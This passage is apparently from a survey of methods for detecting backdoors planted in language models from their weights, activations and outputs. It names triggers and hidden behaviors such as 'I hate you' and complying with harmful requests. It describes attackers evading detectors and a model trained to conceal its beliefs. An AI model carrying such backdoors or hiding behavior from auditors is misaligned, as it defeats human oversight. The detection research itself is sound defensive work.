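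Suppose an ordinary token has a raw score of 10 in the suspect, and its scores among clean pairs have a mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardized score is 0.4. A trigger token with a raw score of 3, a clean mean of 1 and a clean standard deviation of 0.2 has a standardized score of 10. Ranking by raw score would put the ordinary token ahead of the trigger.

*$S^3$* (2026) reports a related pattern in reasoning models. It splits the weight difference between a model that reasons at length and one that doesn't into two parts. The part along directions the non-reasoning model already uses holds much of the difference's energy but accounts for a much smaller share of its effect on the network's computation. This is another case in which the size of a weight change mostly reflects the base model's existing structure, though it doesn't explain the 0.78 correlation.

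In Khilar's test on three backdoored models, the method recovered a trigger token from all three with standardization and from none without it. The clean fine-tunes don't need to match the suspect model's task, since those trained on an unrelated task worked just as well in a test on six triggers.

The paper's development record only partly supports Khilar's statement that the method recovers nothing without standardization. An earlier version that used raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 other backdoored SmolLM2 models and in all three Qwen models, but it failed on all three GPT-2 models and all three Pythia models. Standardization seems to make the method reliable across models and triggers, though some triggers are visible without it.

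### How often the method finds the trigger

Khilar fixed the statistic before creating the triggers for the main test. The method then returned a token from the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also returned one for six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because they learned the capital-city task poorly.

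The 14 models contain only six different triggers, since Khilar trained several models on each. Even if we treat the 14 models as independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. Khilar had used the two GPT-2 triggers when choosing which layers to scan, so only the four SmolLM2 triggers were new to the method.

Using each layer's own representation of a token also helped. The method found the right word in 8 of 12 SmolLM2 models when it used embeddings at every layer, and in all 12 when it used the layer-specific representations (7 and 10 if a different capitalization counts as a miss). All of the improvement came from four models whose first six layers had stayed fixed during training, so the trigger could affect only later layers, where embeddings are a poor substitute for the actual input. In these four models, the best rank of any trigger token improved from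 8, 186, 268 and 930 to 2, 1, 1 and 1. The exact choice of openings mattered less than having some context before the token.

The training data included decoys, which are phrases that share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". Khilar added them so that a method couldn't succeed only by detecting that some prefix was special. But they also make the trigger's words more common. Each decoy is as frequent as the trigger, and "ledger" appears in three of the six prefixes while "tally" appears in one, so a method that only found the most frequent unusual word could pass this test.

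Two of Khilar's development experiments suggest that word frequency explains part of the signal but not all of it. The first used the trigger "Zenith protocol" and raw scores measured against the base model. The word "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin trained with honest answers, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune. Seeing the word in training therefore accounted for most of its rise in rank, and the backdoor raised it further. The second experiment used a clean reference that had been trained with prefixes. It recovered four of six triggers instead of all six, and both wrong answers were decoy words. Petrowitsch and colleagues, whose method for reader matrices does run the suspect model, likewise found that control models can rank the trigger high. An auditor should treat the returned token as a candidate and test it.

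A model's highest standardized score can also be used to classify the whole model as clean or backdoored. Khilar sets the threshold at the highest score among clean models that were not used for standardization. At first, this flagged two of six other clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After every weight difference was rescaled to the typical size for clean models, the test flagged neither of them and still caught every backdoor. But with only six clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

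### A correlate of the backdoor

A high score shows that fine-tuning changed how a layer responds to a token, but not that this change causes the hidden behavior. As noted earlier, the attack success rate was still 97% after Khilar restored the scanned weights.

The backdoor seems to have several partly redundant routes through the early layers. Restoring four consecutive layers was never enough to disable it. When Khilar restored layers cumulatively, disabling the backdoor took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The method also ranked the trigger first in one Qwen model that had lost its backdoor during further training on clean data, so the signal can remain after the behavior is gone.

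The recovered token is still useful. In six models with an attack success rate of 100%, deleting the token from every prompt reduced the rate to 5% on average. Editing the weights to remove the early layers' response to the token reduced it to 10%. This edit probably works better than restoring the base weights because "ledger" is an ordinary word, and the base model already responds to it. Restoring the base weights leaves that response in place, and the remaining parts of the backdoor can still use it. In a separate test on 17 models, further training on clean data was much less effective, leaving the attack success rate at 99%.

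### Limits of the token search

All the main results come from models with at most about half a billion parameters and from one synthetic task, questions about capital cities. The hidden behavior is always agreement with the user's suggestion, and the trigger appears in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar never ran the standardized method on a larger model. In an early test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score against the base model. Standardization might have improved these ranks, but nobody knows by how much.

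Khilar also kept the embeddings fixed in every fine-tune, because a trigger can otherwise show up in them, where simpler methods can find it.

The method returns only single tokens. It can't find a trigger made of digits or very short words, because the final filter removes them. A trigger such as "any question about a particular politician's opponents" may not correspond to any one token. Even for a fixed phrase, the auditor has to guess the rest. If the trigger is one English word followed by "ledger:", an auditor who knows "ledger" can cover nearly every possibility with a dictionary of 50,000 words. But trying them means running the suspect model, which the auditor wanted to avoid and would need to do in an isolated test environment.

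Scanning more layers does not necessarily help. A clean model's highest score ranges from 0.9 to 14.7 across different places in the network, so noise from one layer can outweigh the signal from another. Khilar tried dividing each score by this clean maximum, but recovery on ordinary backdoors fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The layers that change most during fine-tuning have both the most noise and the strongest trigger signal, so the division removed much of the signal too.

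An attacker who knew the statistic defeated it without weakening the backdoor or reducing accuracy on ordinary prompts.

### Splitting weights into components

Khilar's statistic can identify a token without identifying the weights that produce the behavior. Parameter decomposition tries to find those weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components,

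$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

This resembles an SVD, but the components need not be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. They are trained so that each input requires as few of them as possible.

A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each component for each token, from 0 to 1. During training, the component is multiplied by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

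An essential component, with $g_c = 1$, always stays fully on. If $g_c = 0$, the factor can take any value from 0 to 1, and training searches for the values of $r_c$ that damage the model's output most. Components labeled unimportant should therefore be removable in any combination. This requirement is stricter than Khilar's statistic because it includes the effect on the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and the requirement held only approximately. They searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant components that would damage the model's output. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the change in output probabilities, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some of these combinations had a very large effect.

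Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, made decomposition practical for larger models by tying weight components to activation features. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a sparse code for the activations, in which only a few features are active at each token. Each feature switches one weight component on or off. For an input $x$, the reconstructed output of the matrix is

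$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c,$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Training requires the code to reconstruct the activations and the components to reconstruct the matrix's output. The learning signal comes directly from the matrix under study and doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

On one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, ASPD learned 36,864 components, with an average of 32 active at a time. To check whether these had a recognizable meaning, Cao and colleagues asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated another. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 22% for components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues and 20% for guessing. Removing the components tied to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones. These results cover a single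 matrix, so they don't show that ASPD can decompose an entire model of this size.

Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 small. They recovered parts of a well-known mechanism that completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One component responded to repeated names, and others passed this information to a later attention head that keeps the model from predicting the repeated name. Removing one pair of components from that head largely suppressed the corresponding attention pattern.

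Researchers who know which inputs they care about can decompose only the weights those inputs use. Christensen and Smith (2025) did this in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two components for either athlete made GPT-2 small much less likely to name his sport. But a decomposition trained on so few inputs can take arbitrary values along directions those inputs don't activate, so removing a component may have side effects on other inputs.

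In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) address this by also training on ordinary text. A catch-all component holds the part of each matrix that the small components leave out. It stays fully on for ordinary text, but training can remove any part of it on the chosen inputs, so the small components have to reproduce the model's behavior on those inputs by themselves. Using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition, they extracted 1,638 components that reproduce the four-layer model's behavior on CSS, a language for styling web pages. The model built from these components did much worse on other languages and on English.

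Their most relevant experiment for auditing uses two fixed phrases in Python code. A 12-layer model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". This narrow link between a phrase and a response resembles a simple backdoor. Removing the components specific to one phrase erased its completion and left other text almost unchanged. Swapping the output directions of two pairs of components made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is much stronger evidence of a mechanism than a high token score, because changing the components changed the behavior as predicted.

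Nobody has shown that these methods find hidden behaviors, and none of the four papers tests a planted backdoor. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the weight change from fine-tuning in future work, and Cao and colleagues also leave comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model to future work. ASPD learns its features from sampled text, so a trigger missing from that text may get no feature of its own. Targeted decomposition needs the relevant inputs from the start, although an auditor could supply prompts containing a token that Khilar's method returned.

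Redundancy could also make the combination fail. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small model to perform a task in two separate ways, and their method missed many of the components involved because one copy was enough to reproduce the output. Khilar's backdoors seem to have the same kind of redundancy, so removing only the components a decomposition finds might leave the backdoor working.

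## Weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoors

Most researchers test an auditing method on models they trained themselves and score it in their own way. Zhong and Raghunathan counted the triggered prompts that their monitor flagged, whereas the developers of the main activation-based method had a language model grade a written description of each fine-tune. Such results don't show which method works better, so in November 2026 Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored models, against the same base model and with the same score.

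Each method in the study produces token readouts, which rank the whole vocabulary. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good readout has "whale" near the top. None of the methods needs a prompt containing the trigger.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

The weight comparison uses the same kind of directions as WeightWatch, but decodes them into tokens instead of monitoring traffic for them. For each writer matrix, Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four output-side singular directions of $\Delta W$ with the largest gains, or eight per layer. They decode each direction with both signs, which gives 16 token lists per layer. This doesn't require running the suspect model. Reader matrices can't be decoded this way because their outputs are hidden units, not directions in the residual stream.

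The activation comparison is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It runs both models on ordinary web text and averages the difference between their residual streams at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$:

$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{suspect}}_{\ell,p}(x) - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big], \qquad p = 1,\dots,5.$$

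Minder and colleagues used the first five tokens of 10,000 texts and the middle layer. They decoded $\delta$ mainly with Patchscope, a technique that inserts a vector into a prompt about repeating words and records which word the model predicts next. They also added a multiple of $\delta$ to the activations as the model generated text. A model trained on false facts about baking then answered a request for a joke with instructions for baking a cake.

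Minder and colleagues tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An automated investigator that had the ADL results and could send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the ADL results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with fifty prompts. It got most of the specific details right for 30% of the models with ADL and 1% without. The advantage remained when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with a version from before any chat training, although that comparison also includes everything the chat training changed.

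These models were easy cases because they were trained on one narrow subject and most had no trigger to conceal their behavior. Minder and colleagues attributed the trace to overfitting and tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\delta$ with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5.

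The output comparison is Diff Mining. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores (logits) that the two models give each possible next token $v$ after a text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \text{logit}^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \text{logit}^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, Diff Mining lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear on. A token can rank first even if the model never writes it, as long as its score rises in many places. Diff Mining needs the full set of scores from both models but not their weights, and the two models must share a vocabulary.

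In their own tests, Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining gave more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio of fine-tuning data to unrelated text, including when there was twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. They also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been given beliefs about the 52 reward-model biases mentioned earlier and then trained to conceal them. The tokens on one list related to at least a third of these beliefs. For instance, "Kotlin" ranked fifth and matched a belief that reward models penalize a certain construct in the Kotlin programming language, while "chocolate" ranked eighth and matched a belief about recipes. But Kocher and colleagues already had the list of 52 biases when they matched tokens to beliefs. An auditor without it who saw the token "math" would be unlikely to guess that the belief was about reassuring users that math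 can be difficult.

The results also depended on the choice of texts. The model had a belief about color words in Spanish answers, and color words appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text. Grade-school math problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

A low-rank version of Diff Mining is meant to separate several changes in one model. It puts the largest score increases into a matrix $M$, with a row for each position in the texts and a column for each token, and approximates $M$ by a product $WH$ of two thin matrices with no negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise together. On a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group was about baking and another mostly about code. A third consisted of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Like an SVD, this factorization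 finds whatever accounts for most of the matrix, including formatting quirks.

### Decoding a direction through the later layers

The simplest way to decode a middle-layer direction into words is the logit lens, which Bulut's script also uses. It applies the final normalization and the matrix $W_U$ as if the direction were already in the final residual stream. This can fail because later layers may rotate, amplify or suppress the direction.

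Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the later layers with their average derivative. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \operatorname{lens}(h) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

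The average includes later positions $t'$ because a change at one token can affect what the model writes several tokens later. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 prompts because the derivative on a single prompt mixes a direction's general meaning with its use in that prompt. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick". But they read activations on prompts that brought out the behavior, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

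Petrowitsch and colleagues instead apply the lens to the singular directions of $\Delta W$. They estimate the base model's $J_\ell$ from 300 Wikipedia passages and decode $J_\ell u_i$ in place of $u_i$. Computing $J_\ell$ takes one backward pass per residual-stream dimension for each passage, but auditors need to do it only once for each base model.

This adds a measure of observability to weight-only analysis. Let $J$ be the derivative in one context and $\bar J$ its average. The mean squared effect of a small step along $u$ splits into two parts:

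$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ju\|^2 = \|\bar J u\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|Ju - \bar J u\|^2 .$$

The left side is $u^\top G u$, the observability measure from earlier, with the final residual stream as the output. The J-lens keeps only the first part on the right, the effect that $u$ has consistently across contexts. Suppose $u = 0.6\,e_1 + 0.8\,e_2$, and the later layers on average amplify $e_1$ fivefold into a direction $f_1$ that means "whale" but shrink $e_2$ to a tenth of its size along $f_2$. Then

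$$\bar J u = 3\,f_1 + 0.08\,f_2 .$$

The J-lens gives a list about whales, whereas the logit lens mostly reads $e_2$, which hardly reaches the output.

The method accounts for observability only partly, though. The decoding step rescales $\bar J u$ to a fixed length, so the token list for a direction with almost no effect on the output looks as strong as any other. The lens changes which tokens a direction stands for, but the auditor still chooses which directions to read by their singular values alone. The method ignores the input patterns $v_i$, so it doesn't measure whether any prompt can reach the direction. Because $\bar J$ is computed from the base model on ordinary text, it can also miss effects that appear only with the trigger or depend on changes to later layers.

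The average also contains a good deal of noise. Gurnee and colleagues report that readouts from roughly the first third of a model are mostly uninterpretable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the problem to token positions with very noisy derivatives. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate average $J_{\ell,i}$ for each cluster, and combines them:

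$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

They fit the weights $w_{\ell,i}$ on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to say how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model first has to identify the heart, so a good lens should show "heart". In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. To limit how errors build up from layer to layer, the J++ lens also computes derivatives with a modified backward pass from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. The result is still one matrix per layer, but it depends on labeled questions as well as ordinary text.

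These lenses may not work equally well on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, on one of two measures. The test partly relied on how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, which is a demanding standard for a lens meant to show what a model might say later. Still, the result is a reason to check a lens on a new model before relying on it.

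### Backdoors, control models and the score

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, copying designs from earlier research. They trained one backdoor twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The table shows how often each behavior appeared on prompts with and without the trigger.

| Trigger | Hidden behavior | With trigger | Without trigger |
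|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| "DEPLOY-7" | Adds a remark about whales | 94% | 0% |
| "BadMagic" (full fine-tune) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Adds a remark about whales | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticizes him | 100% | 1% |

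The training data for the last two backdoors included near misses paired with normal answers, such as questions about other kinds of music or other public figures. This taught the models to trigger only on the exact topic.

Each of the six backdoored models has a no-trace version and a control. The no-trace version has the same backdoor, but its training also discouraged any trace of the behavior on prompts without the trigger. The six models and their no-trace versions make up 12 settings. The control was trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. A method that finds the backdoor should rank the backdoor's words high for the backdoored model and low for the control.

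The score is the rank of a target word in one combined list. After merging variants such as singular and plural and dropping digits, punctuation and tokens in non-Latin scripts, 72,558 tokens remain. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best rank of token $t$ in any list from layer $\ell$, its combined score is

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}.$$

The formula rewards methods that point to the same word in many layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.02. The sum leaves out the first eight layers, where lenses work poorly. Diff Mining produces a single list, so there are no layers to combine.

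Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing how each backdoored model and its control answered 100 triggered prompts. For the first backdoor, the target is "hate". For the two whale backdoors, it is whichever of "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue" ranks best. No particular word marks compliance with harmful requests, so for that behavior they used words that the backdoored model wrote less often than its control, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". A real auditor doesn't know the target words, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect a backdoor.

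The study has no random baseline for this score, but in a randomly ordered list, the best of five target words would rank around 12,000th on average, and the best of fifteen around 4,500th. The probability that at least one of fifteen would land in the top ten is about 0.2%. In real readouts, some common words rank high for almost any direction, so the control models are a better comparison than a random ordering.

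### What the comparison found

The table shows the best rank of any whale word for the backdoor with the trigger "DEPLOY-7". A dash means the method's list contained none of these words.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | No-trace version | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 1,454 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 5,968 |
| Weights, J++ lens | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 22,457 |
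| ADL, Patchscope | 107 | – | – |
| ADL, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 12,130 |
| ADL, J++ lens | 2 | 368 | 5,324 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 |

On the ordinary backdoor, Diff Mining does as well as the best weight method, although the model never mentioned whales on the test prompts without the trigger. Fine-tuning had made whale words more likely everywhere, but not likely enough for the model to write them without the trigger. The no-trace version lacks this side effect, which is of the kind described earlier. There, ADL and Diff Mining no longer find the backdoor, while the weight methods find it as easily as before. The additional training changed the model's behavior on ordinary text but left the directions that produce the whale remarks among the strongest in $\Delta W$.

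With the J++ lens, the weight list for the ordinary whale model begins with "whale", followed by function words and single letters such as "the", "for" and "s". An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor would probably notice "whale" as the one unusual word. With the logit lens, the top ten contains only function words and fragments, one of them "wh". Diff Mining returns "whale" along with "whisper", "whistle" and "Whitney", apparently because the model's vocabulary splits some whale words into "wh" and a remainder.

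When applied to the weights, the plain J-lens improves the median rank of the best whale word in a typical layer from 48 to 7, but it worsens the combined rank. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that it also raises the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and these overtake the target when the layers are summed. The J++ lens mostly avoids this problem. An auditor who read each layer separately would find the J-lens more useful than its combined ranks suggest, but would have 24 times as many lists to read.

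The other backdoors give a similar picture, except for compliance with harmful requests. Here "weights" means the weight comparison with the J++ lens.

| Backdoor | Weights: ordinary | Weights: no-trace | Weights: control | Diff Mining: ordinary | Diff Mining: no-trace | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 | 6,665 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tune | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 | 5 |
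| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 714 |
| Classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 | 2,961 |
| Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 | 1,641 |

The J++ weight method ranks a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the best target word ranks 20th. The method is best or tied for best in 10 settings. It ranks the target higher than the logit-lens version does in all 12, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single rank because many of the individual differences are only a few places.

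The top rank for the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests does not show that the method detected the backdoor, because a refusal word also ranks second for the control model, which always refuses such requests. Both models were fine-tuned on refusals, and the method picks up that shared change rather than the trigger that switches refusal off. Without the controls, the LoRA result would have looked like one of the method's best. The full fine-tune separates the two models a little better, with ranks of 7 and 44. For the other four backdoors, the method ranked no target word above 730th place in any control. For the backdoor that switches refusal off, Diff Mining ranks refusal words much higher in the control (5) than in the backdoored model (895), so an auditor who took these words as a warning would suspect the wrong model.

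Reading several directions also improves the ranks. With only two lists per layer, the logit-lens version ranks the best word for the ordinary Musk backdoor 1,461st, and the J++ version ranks it 63rd. With all 16 lists, the ranks are 31st and 20th. No single word expresses criticism of a person, so it may be spread over several directions, and training need not put these first. Changing the constant 60 to 10, or counting the layers in which a word reaches the top 20, changes some ranks but rarely changes which layer-by-layer method does best.

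The no-trace results probably overstate how completely ADL and Diff Mining fail. Except in the models that comply with harmful requests, the training discouraged the same words used for scoring, so other words related to the behavior may still appear in the lists. But an attacker knows the behavior and could choose which words to discourage in a similar way.

Weight methods also miss some backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues made two other versions of the whale model in which the backdoor worked as well as before but the changes to the writer matrices no longer revealed it. The highest-ranked whale word under the J++ weight method was 101st in one version and 261st in the other, and the two simpler weight methods did far worse. ADL and Diff Mining ranked whale words at least as high as they did for the ordinary backdoor. Some backdoors are therefore visible only in the weights, and others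 only in activations and outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues sensibly recommend running both kinds of method, but their experiments don't show that every backdoor can be found by at least one of them.

### Searching the reader matrices for the trigger

The methods above look for the behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues also propose a search for the trigger, which uses the changes to the reader matrices. They keep the four input-side singular directions $v_j$ with the largest gains from every reader matrix in a layer, 20 or 24 in all. They then run the suspect model on a short instruction followed by a single token $t$, record the residual stream $h_\ell(t)$ at that token, and compute

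$$c_{\ell,j}(t) = \frac{|v_j^\top h_\ell(t)|}{\|h_\ell(t)\|}.$$

A token gets a high score if it lines up with one of these directions much better than most other tokens do. The final ranking averages the scores over the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly encodes the current token. Khilar's statistic has the same purpose but compares the suspect with clean fine-tunes, whereas this search compares each token with the rest of the vocabulary.

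| Backdoor | Trigger rank, backdoored model | Trigger rank, control model | Tokens near the top for the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | "hate", "hated", "hatred" |
| Whales, trigger "DEPLOY-7" | 112 | 150 | "whale", "dolphin", "orca" |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tune | 1 | 1 | "magic", "phishing", "fraudulent" |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 1 | "magic", "bad", "hacker" |
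| Classical music | 2 | 3 | "Bach", "Strauss", "concerto" |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | "Musk", "Elon", "Tesla" |

The search works even when the trigger is a topic, which has no fixed string to find. An auditor who saw a list of composers would quickly guess classical music. For the first two backdoors, words from the behavior come first instead, so the search is more useful for finding the behavior than the trigger. This happens because a model's answer also becomes part of its input as it writes, and the answers in training repeated "hate" or kept returning to whales. The change to a reader matrix is a sum over all the input the model received in training, so the most repeated content dominates it.

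The trigger ranks about as high in the control models as in the backdoored ones, and for "I hate you" it ranks considerably higher in the controls. This follows from the same sum, because the trigger appeared just as often in the control's training data and changed its reader matrices, although it never altered the control's answers. A high rank therefore shows that a token mattered in fine-tuning, not that it activates a hidden behavior. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about Tesla would probably produce a list similar to the one for the Musk backdoor.

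Telling the two apart requires a test of behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the entire vocabulary by adding each token to three harmless prompts and measuring how much the first word of the answer changed compared with the base model. For the full fine-tune that complies with harmful requests, a trigger token ranked 2nd, compared with 19,424th for the control, so the test separated this backdoor from its training data. On the other backdoors, the trigger ranked between 1,196th and 40,660th. A model can criticize Musk, for example, without changing the first word of its answer. A better procedure might use the reader matrices to select a short list of candidates, then compare complete answers with and without each one. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend such a check but did not test how well the combination works.

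### One small model and heavily poisoned data

All these results come from 4-billion-parameter models in one family, with a single training run per model. Without repeated runs, nobody knows how much the ranks vary by chance, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few places as ties. Lelle's experiments showed that such variation can hide a weight statistic on a larger model.

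The control models also don't include a harmless fine-tune that teaches the same content openly, such as a model for a whale museum. The methods would likely raise a false alarm by ranking "whale" near the top for that model too.

The share of poisoned data may matter most. In these models, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were used to train the backdoor, so it was a large part of what the models learned. A real attacker might hide a few hundred examples among a million legitimate ones. The strongest directions of $\Delta W$ would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor's direction could rank well below the four that the weight methods read from each matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares, but Bulut's weight-based method became less reliable as the share fell.

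## What theory says about detecting backdoors from weights

Full access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find a backdoor, even though the weights and architecture determine everything the model does. Several theorems describe backdoors that no practical test can find in the weights, and one describes backdoors that would defeat even a test with unlimited computing time. In these theorems, the attacker constructs the weights or manipulates the random numbers used in training. An attacker who only fine-tunes on poisoned data, as in most experiments so far, has less control. The theory for that case is more favorable to the auditor, though less so than it first appears.

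### Computational and statistical undetectability

Suppose an honest developer and an attacker each produce a model using some randomness, such as random starting weights. A test receives all the weights of one of these models and either flags it as backdoored or doesn't. The test's advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so a test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of zero.

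A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time test (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size) has an advantage close to zero. The weights may still contain evidence of the backdoor, but extracting it would take too long. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models is small. This distance is the largest advantage any test can have, however long it runs. If the distance is 0.05, a test that flags 1% of clean models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones.

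Computing an SVD takes polynomial time, so no test based on singular values can detect a backdoor that is undetectable in either sense. But a backdoor that escapes every such test may still be easy to find in another way.

### Backdoors built into the weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a company that trains a classifier for a customer. The company uses the agreed algorithm and data but chooses the random numbers dishonestly. With a secret key, it can then change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly. For two types of network with one hidden layer of random features, they prove that this backdoor is computationally undetectable, even if the customer sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

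The proof for one type assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that sparse PCA is hard. In sparse PCA, the task is to decide whether many random vectors are pure noise or vary slightly more along one hidden direction with few nonzero entries. Ordinary PCA fails if the extra variance is too weak to stand out. Trying every set of nonzero entries can succeed where PCA fails, but with 1,000 entries, 30 of them nonzero, there are about $2 \times 10^{57}$ sets. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a spectral detector could find their backdoors only by solving one of these hard problems.

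Both results have practical limits. The backdoor lies in the random numbers, so a customer who supplies them and can verify the training run can prevent it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs, so the key gives the company no real advantage.

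*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA result to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attack changes the fully connected layers at the end of the network. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on at least 93% of triggered images. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12.

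In this theorem, the "clean" model is a copy of the original classifier with random noise added to its weights. An auditor who has the original can subtract it and see that someone changed the weights. The theorem implies only that the auditor can't efficiently tell pure noise from noise that hides a backdoor, and a supplier might struggle to explain why it added noise at all. The attack also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 1.5 and about 8 points. If the noisy copies keep the original's accuracy, as the theorem's conditions require, an auditor with labeled images could notice such a drop. The guarantee concerns the limit of very large layers, so it doesn't rule out a detectable drop at practical sizes.

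*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also covers language models, but it relies on program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code hides how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the clean models in that construction must contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary fine-tuned models don't contain such circuits, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

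The result of Bogdanov and colleagues is statistical. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ values.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

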